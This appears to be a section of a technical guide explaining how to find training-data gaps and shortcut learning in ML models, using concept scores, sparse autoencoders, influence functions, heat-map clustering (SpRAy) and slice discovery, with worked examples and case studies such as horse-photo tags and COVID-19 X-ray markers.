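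For a photograph that produces activity h, the product ∇f(h)·v is the rate at which the cow score f changes as the activity moves in the grass direction v. If this rate is positive for 80 of 100 cow photographs, the grass concept's score for cows is 0.8. Even two random groups of photographs produce some direction, so the developer repeats the test with random groups and keeps only results that clearly differ from the random ones. The concept's score depends on how often the rate is positive, not on its size, so a score of 0.8 may reflect 80 tiny effects.

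The main limit is that someone has to think of the concept first. Nobody would have collected pictures of metal tokens before suspecting that a pneumonia detector used them to identify the hospital.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without such a list. Single units in a large network often respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity h from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

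z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the features z to zero. Another version keeps only the k largest features. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen language models, keeps 50 or 100 of roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features.

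The features come without names. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) labels each one by giving a language model ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't, then asking what the first ten have in common.

These features can help locate a classifier's mistakes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a tool that takes all the texts that activate one feature, such as a feature for sports statistics in news articles, and shows which classes the model confuses on them. A developer could find that the model does badly on a kind of text nobody had thought to tag, provided the labelled data include such texts.

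### Comparing datasets by their features

Jiang and colleagues use the features to study text rather than the model the features come from. They run each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B from 2024, and record which of about 61,500 labelled features activate anywhere in the document. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text or the one that will train on it. To compare two datasets, they subtract the share of documents that activate each feature in one from the share in the other, which gives a list of differences. In tests with known differences, a language model scored how well the top five features matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of writing.

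They also compared replies from ten current chatbots. Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than the others. Asking a language model directly to find such differences cost two to eight times as much, and the differences it found were smaller on average.

Within one dataset, they look for features that occur together more often than chance would predict, using

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i)p(j))] / (−log p(i, j)),

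where p(i) is the share of documents with feature i and p(i, j) is the share with both. The value is 1 if two features always occur together and −1 if they never do. In the 200 training photographs of cows and camels, half show a cow, half show grass, and the same half show both. This gives log(0.5/0.25) / (−log 0.5) = 1 for cow and grass, and −1 for cow and sand. To skip obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", Jiang and colleagues keep only pairs whose labels differ in meaning. Cow and grass would pass this filter.

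Their most complete example concerns Tulu 3, a language model from 2024. In 10,000 of its training examples, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answer. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems contained "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the answers. A language model that searched the same data did not find the pattern.

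Finding the phrase in the data did not show that Tulu 3 had learned it, so the researchers wrote new prompts and varied the suspected triggers. Tulu 3 used the phrase, and a comparable Llama model never did. Having several parts and a named character triggered the phrase even in some coding questions. The researchers found the shortcut in the data before testing the model, the reverse of the usual order.

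Similar methods exist for images. *LatentDiff* (2026) combines a sparse autoencoder with an estimate of how much more likely each image is in one dataset than in another to find the most distinctive images. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how often a concept appears in generated images with how often it should appear given the data. A generator that rarely draws objects on white backgrounds may still have been trained on plenty of them.

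*Qwen-Scope* applies the same idea to test sets. It defines a test set's coverage as the features that at least one question activates at its last word or symbol. MATH (competition problems) activates 63% of the features that GSM8K (school word problems) activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. The Qwen Team concludes that a test suite with MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That may be reasonable for ranking models, but anyone worried about gaps should first look at the 37% of GSM8K's features that MATH never activates.

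There is some evidence that these features reflect real properties of test sets. The Qwen Team measured how few questions from each of 17 test sets were needed to rank 26 model checkpoints in the same order as the full set. Estimates based only on the features, without running the checkpoints, had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with these measurements.

### Filling in missing features

In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for features missing from a small training set. They collect a larger "anchor" dataset for the same task, list the task-relevant features it activates, and remove those the training set already covers. A language model then writes examples for each remaining feature, and the researchers keep only the examples that activate that feature. One feature missing from a dataset of toxic messages concerned requests for help cheating on an exam.

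In one experiment on detecting toxic messages, the researchers kept the number of synthetic examples at 200 and increased the share of missing features those examples covered from 30% to 100%. The detector improved at each step. This is better evidence for the effect of coverage than the correlation of 0.95 between coverage and performance that they also report, because the number of examples was fixed and so cannot explain the improvement.

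The size of the benefit is less clear. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the Llama model scored 38.97 before the new training and 49.59 after training on the full human-labelled dataset. With the synthetic data, it scored 62.60 in the paper's comparison with other methods, well above the human-labelled result, but 49.12 in its comparison of model families, slightly below that result.

*Qwen-Scope* reports a similar experiment with examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The synthetic examples covered 99.74% of the target features, but this is less informative than the results after training, because the researchers wrote the examples for those features and discarded any that failed to activate them. Qwen3-8B handled 71.75% of test requests correctly after training on 8,000 real examples, and 78.75% after training on 120,000. Training on a mix of 4,000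 real and 4,000 synthetic examples brought it close to 78.75%.

Both methods count features one at a time, so, like histograms, they can overlook missing combinations. The cow and camel photographs would cover all four features without showing a cow on sand. Li and colleagues' method also can't find a missing feature if the anchor dataset lacks it too.

### Selecting from data that already exist

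Features can also guide the choice of training examples from a large pool. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, add an example only if it activates a feature that the selection doesn't yet include. They trained Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, on 1,000 of the 52,000 examples in a set of instructions called Alpaca. The model followed 26.8% of test prompts, compared with 21.6% with the best rival selection method and 36.2% with the full set. With 3,000 examples, choosing the longest instructions did slightly better than their method (30.3% against 29.8%). The number of active features in a text also correlated with its length (0.92), so selecting for variety partly means selecting long texts.

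In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) also consider how training on an example would change the model. They started with about 103,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. For each problem, they projected the gradients from a small model's attempts onto the autoencoder's features. They kept problems whose gradients were strong and did not repeat those of problems already chosen, then added the problems the small model never solved. They ordered the selection from easy to hard, with related problems together.

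Training on a selection of about 43% of the problems raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six tests from 49.5% to 52.6%. It also reached a set level of accuracy in 42% fewer steps. The same selection raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 60.0% to 61.9%. These gains come from the combination of selection and ordering, and they do not show that the pool lacked any kind of problem.

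### What access to internals costs

Some of these methods don't transfer even between neural networks. Standard Grad-CAM needs convolutional layers, and relevance propagation needs new rules for new kinds of layer. A sparse autoencoder describes one layer of one model, so the Qwen Team had to train a separate one for every layer of seven models. Li and colleagues suggest that one layer may not be enough to capture complex reasoning.

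Data chosen or written using one model's features can still be used to train another model. Jing and colleagues used small models to choose problems for a larger one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, data written for features of a Llama model improved a Qwen model more than data written for the Qwen model's own features. In both cases, the developers reused the data, which any model can train on, but not the autoencoder.

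Labels are a harder problem because they come from a handful of examples and may not hold elsewhere. In *Qwen-Scope*, a few features that were more often active on toxic English text identified such text with an F1 score above 0.90 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). The same features worked fairly well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. A developer who used them to count toxic messages in Amharic would probably conclude that the dataset contained too few.

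Features can be missing as well. The autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 features, but they found only 61,521 descriptions, possibly because its makers had removed many features for harmful content. Another problem is "absorption", in which a general feature stays inactive in some cases where its concept is present because a more specific feature activates instead.

For these reasons, Jiang and colleagues relabelled the 200 features with the largest differences before interpreting them, then had a language model check the resulting claims against every response. When a feature seems absent from a dataset, a developer can also search the texts for the concept without using the feature, since a few clear examples would show that the feature missed it.

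## Which training examples are behind a prediction?

An explanation can attribute a prediction to training examples instead of features. If a model labels a cow on sand as a camel, such an explanation lists the training photographs that made it more likely to predict "camel". Someone can then check those photographs directly.

### Leaving one example out

The most direct method is to remove one training example, retrain the model and see how the loss on the test input changes. The example helped that prediction if the loss rises and harmed it if the loss falls. Checking 20,000 examples this way takes 20,000 retrainings.

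Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics, estimate the same changes from the gradients and second derivatives of a single fitted model. Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples and θ̂ the parameters that minimise it. The derivation has four steps:

1. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero: ∇R(θ̂) = 0.
2. Give one example z a little extra weight ε. The new minimum satisfies ∇R(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.
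3. Near θ̂, moving the parameters by Δ changes ∇R by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. This gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. Multiplying the resulting Δ by the gradient of the test loss gives

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient on the right measures the removed example's pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters against that pull, and the gradient on the left converts the resulting parameter change into a change in the test loss.

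### A worked case with four points

Suppose the model is a line through the origin, y = θx, with loss ½(y − θx)². The training points are (1, 2), (1, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 9), where the 9 is a typing error for 4. Least squares gives θ̂ = Σxy/Σx² = 30/10 = 3, although the slope without the error would be 2.

For the wrong point, the gradient is −(9 − 6) × 2 = −6. The Hessian is the average of x², which is 2.5. The estimated change in the slope is therefore ¼ × (−6)/2.5 = −0.6. Refitting without the point gives a slope of 12/6 = 2, so the exact change is −1.

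| Point removed | Estimated change in slope | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), either copy | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| (2, 4) | +0.40 | +0.67 |
| (2, 9) | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The estimates rank the points correctly but are all too small. In this model, the exact change is the estimate divided by 1 − x²/Σx², and this divisor is 0.6 for the wrong point. If the point contributed only 1% of Σx², as it might in a larger dataset, the estimate would be only about 1% too small.

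For the test point (1, 2), removing the wrong point reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0, but the formula predicts a fall of 0.6, which would make the loss negative. The predicted fall is too large because the formula extends the slope of the loss in a straight line, while the actual loss is curved.

Removing several points at once makes the error larger. For the two points at x = 2, the estimates add up to −0.2, but refitting without both changes the slope by −1. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds second-order terms to the formula to reduce this error, and for linear models the estimates came closer to the results of retraining.

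### Why deep networks are harder

The derivation assumes that training reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Developers usually stop training a deep network before it reaches a minimum, and its loss has flat directions, so H has no inverse. Koh and Liang address this with damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of H. They tested it on a network with 2,616 parameters trained on a tenth of MNIST. For the 100 most influential examples, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. They measured the actual changes by removing each example and continuing training from the existing parameters, which avoids the randomness of a fresh start.

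*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate in small networks, often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise for ImageNet, a large image collection.

Part of the mismatch arises because damping changes what the influence estimate measures. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), the damped estimate, with a common approximation to the Hessian, describes how the parameters would approximately move if training gave the example less weight. It also assumes a penalty that keeps the parameters and outputs close to their current values. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this version for language models. A developer who wants to know what a freshly trained model would do without the example needs to use a different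 method or retrain the model.

### Checkpoint tracing and Data Shapley

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which estimates a training example's influence on a prediction without using the Hessian. A training step on example z, with learning rate η, lowers the loss on test example z_test by about η∇L(z_test)·∇L(z). TracIn adds up these products over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

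A training example can help early in training and do harm later. In the worked case, if training starts at a slope of 0, the wrong point's gradient there is −18 and the test point's is −2. Their product is positive because the wrong point pushes the slope up towards 2. At a slope of 3 the gradients are −6 and 1, so the product is negative and the wrong point does harm. The total therefore depends on which checkpoints the developer saved.

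The accuracy of these estimates also depends on how the model was trained. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that trajectory-based methods usually assume plain gradient descent, while most developers use AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. They compared estimates with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step. At the lowest learning rates they tried, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. At the highest learning rate for Llama, the correlation with AdamW accounted for was only 0.28. Errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training.

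*Data Shapley* (2019) measures how much each training example contributes to a model's overall performance. It applies the same credit-sharing rule as Shapley values for features, but the players are training examples and the payout V(S) is the performance of a model trained on the subset S. Suppose a training set's only images of a cow on sand are two identical copies. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a value of zero, whereas Data Shapley divides the credit between them. An exact calculation would require training a model on every subset, so in practice developers estimate the values. The values also depend on the test data used to measure performance. If those data contain no cows on sand, neither copy gets any credit for helping the model recognise them.

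### Wrong labels and small groups

Koh and Liang tested whether influence estimates could help find wrong labels. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails for a spam filter, then simulated a reviewer who could check only some of the emails. They ranked each email by the estimated effect that removing it from training would have on the model's loss on that same email. Checking emails in this order, which requires no test data, found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random.

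An influential example can still be correct. The 9 in the worked case would have the same influence if it were a correct measurement of an unusual case. Koh and Liang found that ambiguous examples, such as a training image showing both a dog and a fish, can also be highly influential. Someone therefore has to recheck each label before changing or deleting it.

They also created a fault in the training data for a small group. The data covered about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals, and the model predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of them had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the 21 children who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test data.

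The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. The researchers then picked a misclassified child at random and computed the influence of every training patient on that prediction. The four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients. The child who had not returned was helpful, and the other three were harmful.

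This is strong evidence that the prediction depended on four records, and counting the children in the training data confirms how few there were. But the researchers had planted the fault, and they could compute the influence on a misclassified child only because the test data included labelled children.

### Patients whose extubation failed

Jia and colleagues used influence functions on a problem that was already in their data. Their model predicted whether a patient on a ventilator would be ready within the next hour for extubation, the removal of the breathing tube. Some patients in the records needed the tube again within 48 hours. Doctors may have removed it too early, in which case the label "ready" was wrong for these patients.

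The researchers trained one convolutional network without the failed extubations and another with them. *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021), a thesis with a chapter based on the same study, reports that including the failed extubations slightly reduced accuracy. The researchers then picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without the failures correctly predicted that the patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

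Three of the 15 most harmful training examples for this patient came from patients whose extubation had failed. Among the most influential examples from such patients, more were harmful than helpful. The researchers decided to exclude patients with failed extubations and took the first network forward to validation, but had not put it into clinical use.

Three out of 15 may be weak evidence. The cohort in the thesis fell from 2,685 patients to 2,299 after the researchers excluded failed extubations and patients ventilated for less than eight hours, so failures made up at most 386 of the 2,685, or 14%. At that share, 15 randomly chosen examples would include about two from failures, assuming that patients contributed similar numbers of examples. If failures were much rarer, three would be stronger evidence.

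The disagreement between the two networks is more direct evidence, because the researchers trained one of them with the whole group removed. But it involves only one patient, and networks trained on the same data can also disagree because of their random starting points. Training several networks with the group and several without it, then comparing their errors on many patients, would separate the effect of removing the group from the effect of the starting points.

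Excluding these patients also left none of them in the final cohort for training or testing, though they would be common in practice. The thesis cites studies in which up to 25% of extubations failed. If the labels were the problem, doctors could instead correct them by reviewing the hours before each failed extubation.

### When no relevant example appears

Suppose a model misclassifies a photograph of a cow on sand, and none of the 50 most influential training photographs shows a cow on sand. The training set may contain no such photographs, but there are several other possible explanations.

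An example that the model fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, and so no influence. In the worked case, adding or removing the point (2, 6) leaves the slope at 3. Similarly, a network may have memorised its few photographs of cows on sand and still misclassify a new one. If there are many such photographs, each may have little influence because the others remain when it is removed. The influence estimates may also be wrong.

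It is also hard to judge which examples are relevant. Koh and Liang found that some of the most helpful training images for recognising a fish were photographs of dogs. Influence functions rank whatever data exist, so some example always comes first, even if nothing in the dataset resembles the test input.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often attribution misses relevant examples. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each fact. For one question, the usual scoring ranked a relevant document 1,499th out of 1,500. TRAK, a widely used method, found about 90% of the relevant documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. BM25, which only compares the words in the question and the document, did well throughout, partly because the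 invented names were distinctive.

One cause was that well-learned examples have small gradients. The standard loss multiplies the gradient for each word or word fragment by 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the correct one. The words that state a fact therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient once the model has learned that fact. Removing the 1 − p factor and averaging only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of relevant documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

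A developer who suspects a coverage gap should therefore search the training data directly, by tag, by keyword or by similarity to the misclassified input. If an influence ranking contains no relevant examples, that is a reason to do this search, but it cannot replace it.

### How accurate is attribution for language models?

Removing documents and retraining is a stricter test of an attribution method than checking whether it finds relevant text. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured its accuracy on an existing set of factual questions. Accuracy fell by 8% with standard TRAK and by 40% with their change to the loss. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so many of these tests are small. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrained from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples, but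 only for four generated texts.

In another common test, researchers remove random groups of training examples and retrain the model without each group to measure how the loss changes. They also predict each change by adding up the attribution scores of the removed examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes.

Retraining on the same data with a different random start gives a different model, so no method can predict all the differences from the data. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore keeps the starting point and the order of the data fixed, and predicts how that particular model would have turned out if some examples had been removed. It works backwards through every training step to calculate the exact gradient of the test loss with respect to each example's weight. When a random 1% of the data was removed, its predictions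 scored a nearly perfect 0.96 for a small image network, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, they scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance.

These results do not extend to every training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC to the full training of a language model with 86 million parameters, and the calculation overflowed. With the size of the gradients limited, MAGIC scored only 0.17 to 0.22. On a model with 152 million parameters, it scored 0.86 to 0.99 over four short stretches of 100 training steps. A simple comparison of gradients at a single checkpoint scored close to zero. Deng and colleagues also found larger errors over longer runs, so the success with Gemma may be partly because fine-tuning is usually much shorter than training from scratch.

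MAGIC also requires a lot of computation, because it needs a separate backward pass through training for every prediction. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, use each pass to measure influence on a weighted combination of predictions, then estimate the influence on each prediction from a few such passes. They tested this on a language model with 92 million parameters. *dattri-LLM* (2026) offers a software library that runs older gradient methods on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest existing libraries. But calculating the scores faster does not make them agree better with retraining.

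### From past influence to new data

An example that taught a model something may be of little use in the next round of training, because the model has already learned it. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper without new experiments, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should look for the property that made the influential documents useful or harmful, then test that property on new data.

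Their main example is an earlier attempt to make a language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The influence scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd words in harmless text. When the researchers separated out the toxic passages and penalised only those during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten, with little loss of fluency.

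We don't yet know whether what they learned would work on a different collection of text, or whether a cheap toxicity classifier would do as well for the same total cost. Matlin and colleagues also point out that a successful change to the data does not prove that the explanation behind it was right. Likewise, the ventilator model was slightly more accurate without the failed extubations, but that does not show their labels were wrong.

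Some developers already use attribution to choose data. Deng and colleagues scored examples during training by their effect over the next few steps, which often worked as well as or better than scoring them over the whole run. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to guide data collection for systems that learn by imitating demonstrations. It estimates how changing each demonstration's weight would affect performance in the setting where the system will work. Developers need a way to measure performance in that setting, and a test set can't provide one if both it and the training data are missing the same cases.

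## How can explanations expose a gap that the test set shares?

A random split gives the training and test sets roughly the same share of every kind of photograph, so a shortcut that works in one usually works in the other. Evidence that the model relies on a shortcut therefore has to come from outside the test score. Heat maps or groups of errors can suggest a shortcut, which can then be tested with data from another source or deliberately altered inputs.

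### Grouping heat maps

Nobody can study thousands of heat maps one at a time. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heat maps into groups so that a person has to inspect only a few examples of each. It has five steps:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of one class, in this case with layer-wise relevance propagation.
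2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, in this case 20 by 20 cells.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it. In the matrix W, the entry wᵢⱼ is 1 if maps i and j have a link and 0 if they don't.
4. Compute L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix with each map's number of links, and find the eigenvalues of L. The number of zero eigenvalues is the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the developer looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.
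5. Assign the maps to groups with a standard clustering method, and look at the images in any group that seems odd.

Suppose there are six heat maps, three highlighting an animal and three highlighting a tag, and each map has links to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If one link joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The jump still comes after the second. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which works on the same principle.)

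### The horses and the tag

The researchers applied the method to PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. They compared a neural network, pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection, with an older model called a Fisher vector classifier. They measured average precision, which is how well a model ranks photographs of a class above the rest. The two models scored almost the same on horses, with 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

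The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's often highlighted a source tag in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs in both the training and test sets had such a tag because they came from the same horse-themed website. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing.

SpRAy divided the older model's heat maps for horses into four groups:

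- a horse and rider
- a tag in an upright photograph
- hurdles and other signs of a riding competition
- a tag in a wide photograph

The network's maps formed one main group. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones, since the tag covers so few pixels.

The researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual heat maps, so the horse example shows only that SpRAy can recover a known fault. The aeroplane example is better evidence because SpRAy found a fault that inspecting heat maps by hand for all 20 classes had not revealed. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

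They tested the tag in a similar way. Removing it from a horse photograph stopped the older model from recognising the horse but hardly changed the network's output. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the older model classified the image as a horse.

The original test set could have provided part of this evidence. It contained both tagged and untagged photographs of horses, and the older model recognized the horse in a much larger share of the tagged ones. But someone had to know about the tag before making that comparison. The tag was also typical of horse photographs in particular, so the test set had few or no tagged photographs of anything else, and the researchers had to make one.

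SpRAy is less suited to finding a shortcut that works for a whole class, because there may then be no odd group of heat maps. The older model recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. The average heat map for boats showed this reliance on water. If every cow in a collection stands on grass, a developer should inspect the largest group of heat maps as well as the small ones.

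### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021, trained similar networks and examined what they had learned. They used two datasets, each of which combined two collections:

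| | X-rays without COVID-19 | X-rays with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from one US hospital | 408 from scientific articles and websites |
| Dataset II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

All of a patient's X-rays were on the same side of each split, so the networks could not score well by recognising patients. But in both datasets, the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different collections. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as lettering style, therefore predicted the label in the training and test sets alike.

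Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out X-rays from the same dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on their own test set and badly on the other, although the researchers had expected Dataset II to be safer because its X-rays came from one region.

The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. They also highlighted the image edges, arrows and other annotations, and the laterality markers that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and vice versa. This network changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but also changed the markers and the image edges.

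To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the X-ray with the disease (a drop of 5.63 in log odds) and rose about a million-fold for the one without (a rise of 13.85). As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the markers had a significantly larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 collection, raised the log odds by 6.57. These figures come from single examples, so they show that the networks could depend heavily on such features but not how often they did.

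The external test showed how much performance depended on patterns that did not hold elsewhere. The heat maps could not have shown this, because they highlighted both lungs and markers in the same networks and did not indicate how many correct answers would remain without the markers. But the external test alone could not identify the cause of the drop. DeGrave and colleagues considered several possible causes. Simpler models did no better on the external data. Counting Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not help either, so a difference in labelling is an unlikely explanation.

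An external test set can also share a gap with the training data. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network can use signs of the patient's sex to score better on both. The researchers found that networks could recognise sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in either dataset, and that differences in patient positioning also carried over from one dataset to the other. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. This is reasonable, since half of the performance had already disappeared and shared shortcuts probably account for some of the rest, but they did not measure how much.

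Another approach is to search the data for a particular shortcut before training the diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate the COVID-19 X-rays from the others, the shortcut exists in the data. The classifiers detected both of these shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. A negative result rules out only the shortcuts tested, so a sharpness classifier, for example, would not detect a difference in shoulder position.

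### Finding groups of errors automatically

Slice discovery starts from a model's errors instead of heat maps. A slice is a group of inputs that a person can describe, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without chest drains. Doctors use drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that has learned to rely on the drain may miss untreated patients. If nobody has recorded which X-rays show a drain, the developer has to find this slice among the model's errors.

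Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, an early example, do this in three steps.

1. Embed: a model trained on paired images and text, such as CLIP, turns each labelled image into a list of numbers z. Images with similar content get similar numbers.
2. Cluster by error: a statistical model divides the images into groups with similar content, true labels y and predictions ŷ. It chooses the groups to maximise Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) P(zᵢ | j) [P(yᵢ | j) P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ, where i runs over images and j over groups. A larger γ gives more weight to labels and predictions relative to content.
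3. Describe: the program averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and finds the phrase whose embedding best matches the result.

Subtracting the class average matters. Without it, the best description of a group of misclassified cows on sand might simply be "cow".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known slices. It identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The slices included rare ones, ones with many wrong labels, and ones where a correlation in the data had misled the model. Shortcuts produce this last kind, and for photographs, a much simpler method that sorts images by true and predicted class found them better than Domino's clustering did. That makes sense for the cows and camels, because most cows that a model relying on background mistakes for camels would be cows on sand.

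Newer methods try to give better descriptions. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts such as "lake" or "medium size", then predict the class from those concepts alone. It clusters the model's errors by the concepts that contributed most to them. If the concepts in a group are correct but the class is wrong, the likely cause is a combination of concepts that was rare in training. One such group in a dataset of faces was blond men without big noses, who made up about 1.5% of the men, whereas blond women without big noses made up about 22% of the women. To use this method, developers need images labelled with concepts and a model built to use them.

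On Waterbirds, a standard test in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water, 83% of the ten clearest examples in CB-SLICE's groups belonged to the known slice, compared with 62% for Domino on the same model. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% for Domino on the same test. The models and settings differ, but the choice of labelled data may also explain some of the difference between the two Domino results. The official Waterbirds validation set lacks the misleading correlation, so Konforti and colleagues replaced it with images from the training set. This made their test more realistic, since a developer who doesn't know about a shortcut will usually have only data that contain it.

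GH-ESD, developed at Apple, finds errors in individual objects within a photograph. A language model proposes descriptions of difficult cases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model scores how well each object fits the description, and the program keeps the description if errors become more common as the score rises. On a benchmark with slices defined by experts, 73% of GH-ESD's ten best matches were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method, HiBug2. Descriptions based on general knowledge alone reached 62% and those based on the dataset alone reached 21%, so most of the method's success came from knowledge outside the dataset.

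A program that tries many slices will also find some with high error rates by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) addresses this by shuffling the slice labels among the examples to see how large a difference chance can produce, then rechecking the slices that pass on held-out examples. In 160 questions about linked tables, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% wrong when the answer needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% wrong otherwise, and this difference passed both checks. No slice passed on either of two public benchmarks. But in simulations with samples of the same size, the method detected a true 15-percentage-point difference less than 10% of the time, so the benchmarks may well contain slices that it missed. Held-out examples from the same source protect only against chance, because they share any gap in that source.

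### Slices with no examples

None of these methods can measure errors on a kind of input missing from the labelled data. If the data contain no cows on sand, there are no misclassified ones to cluster and no error rate to calculate. The 1,235 settings used to evaluate Domino did not include this case. Rare slices made up between 1% and 10% of their class, and the misleading correlations were always below 0.8, so some exceptions remained in the data.

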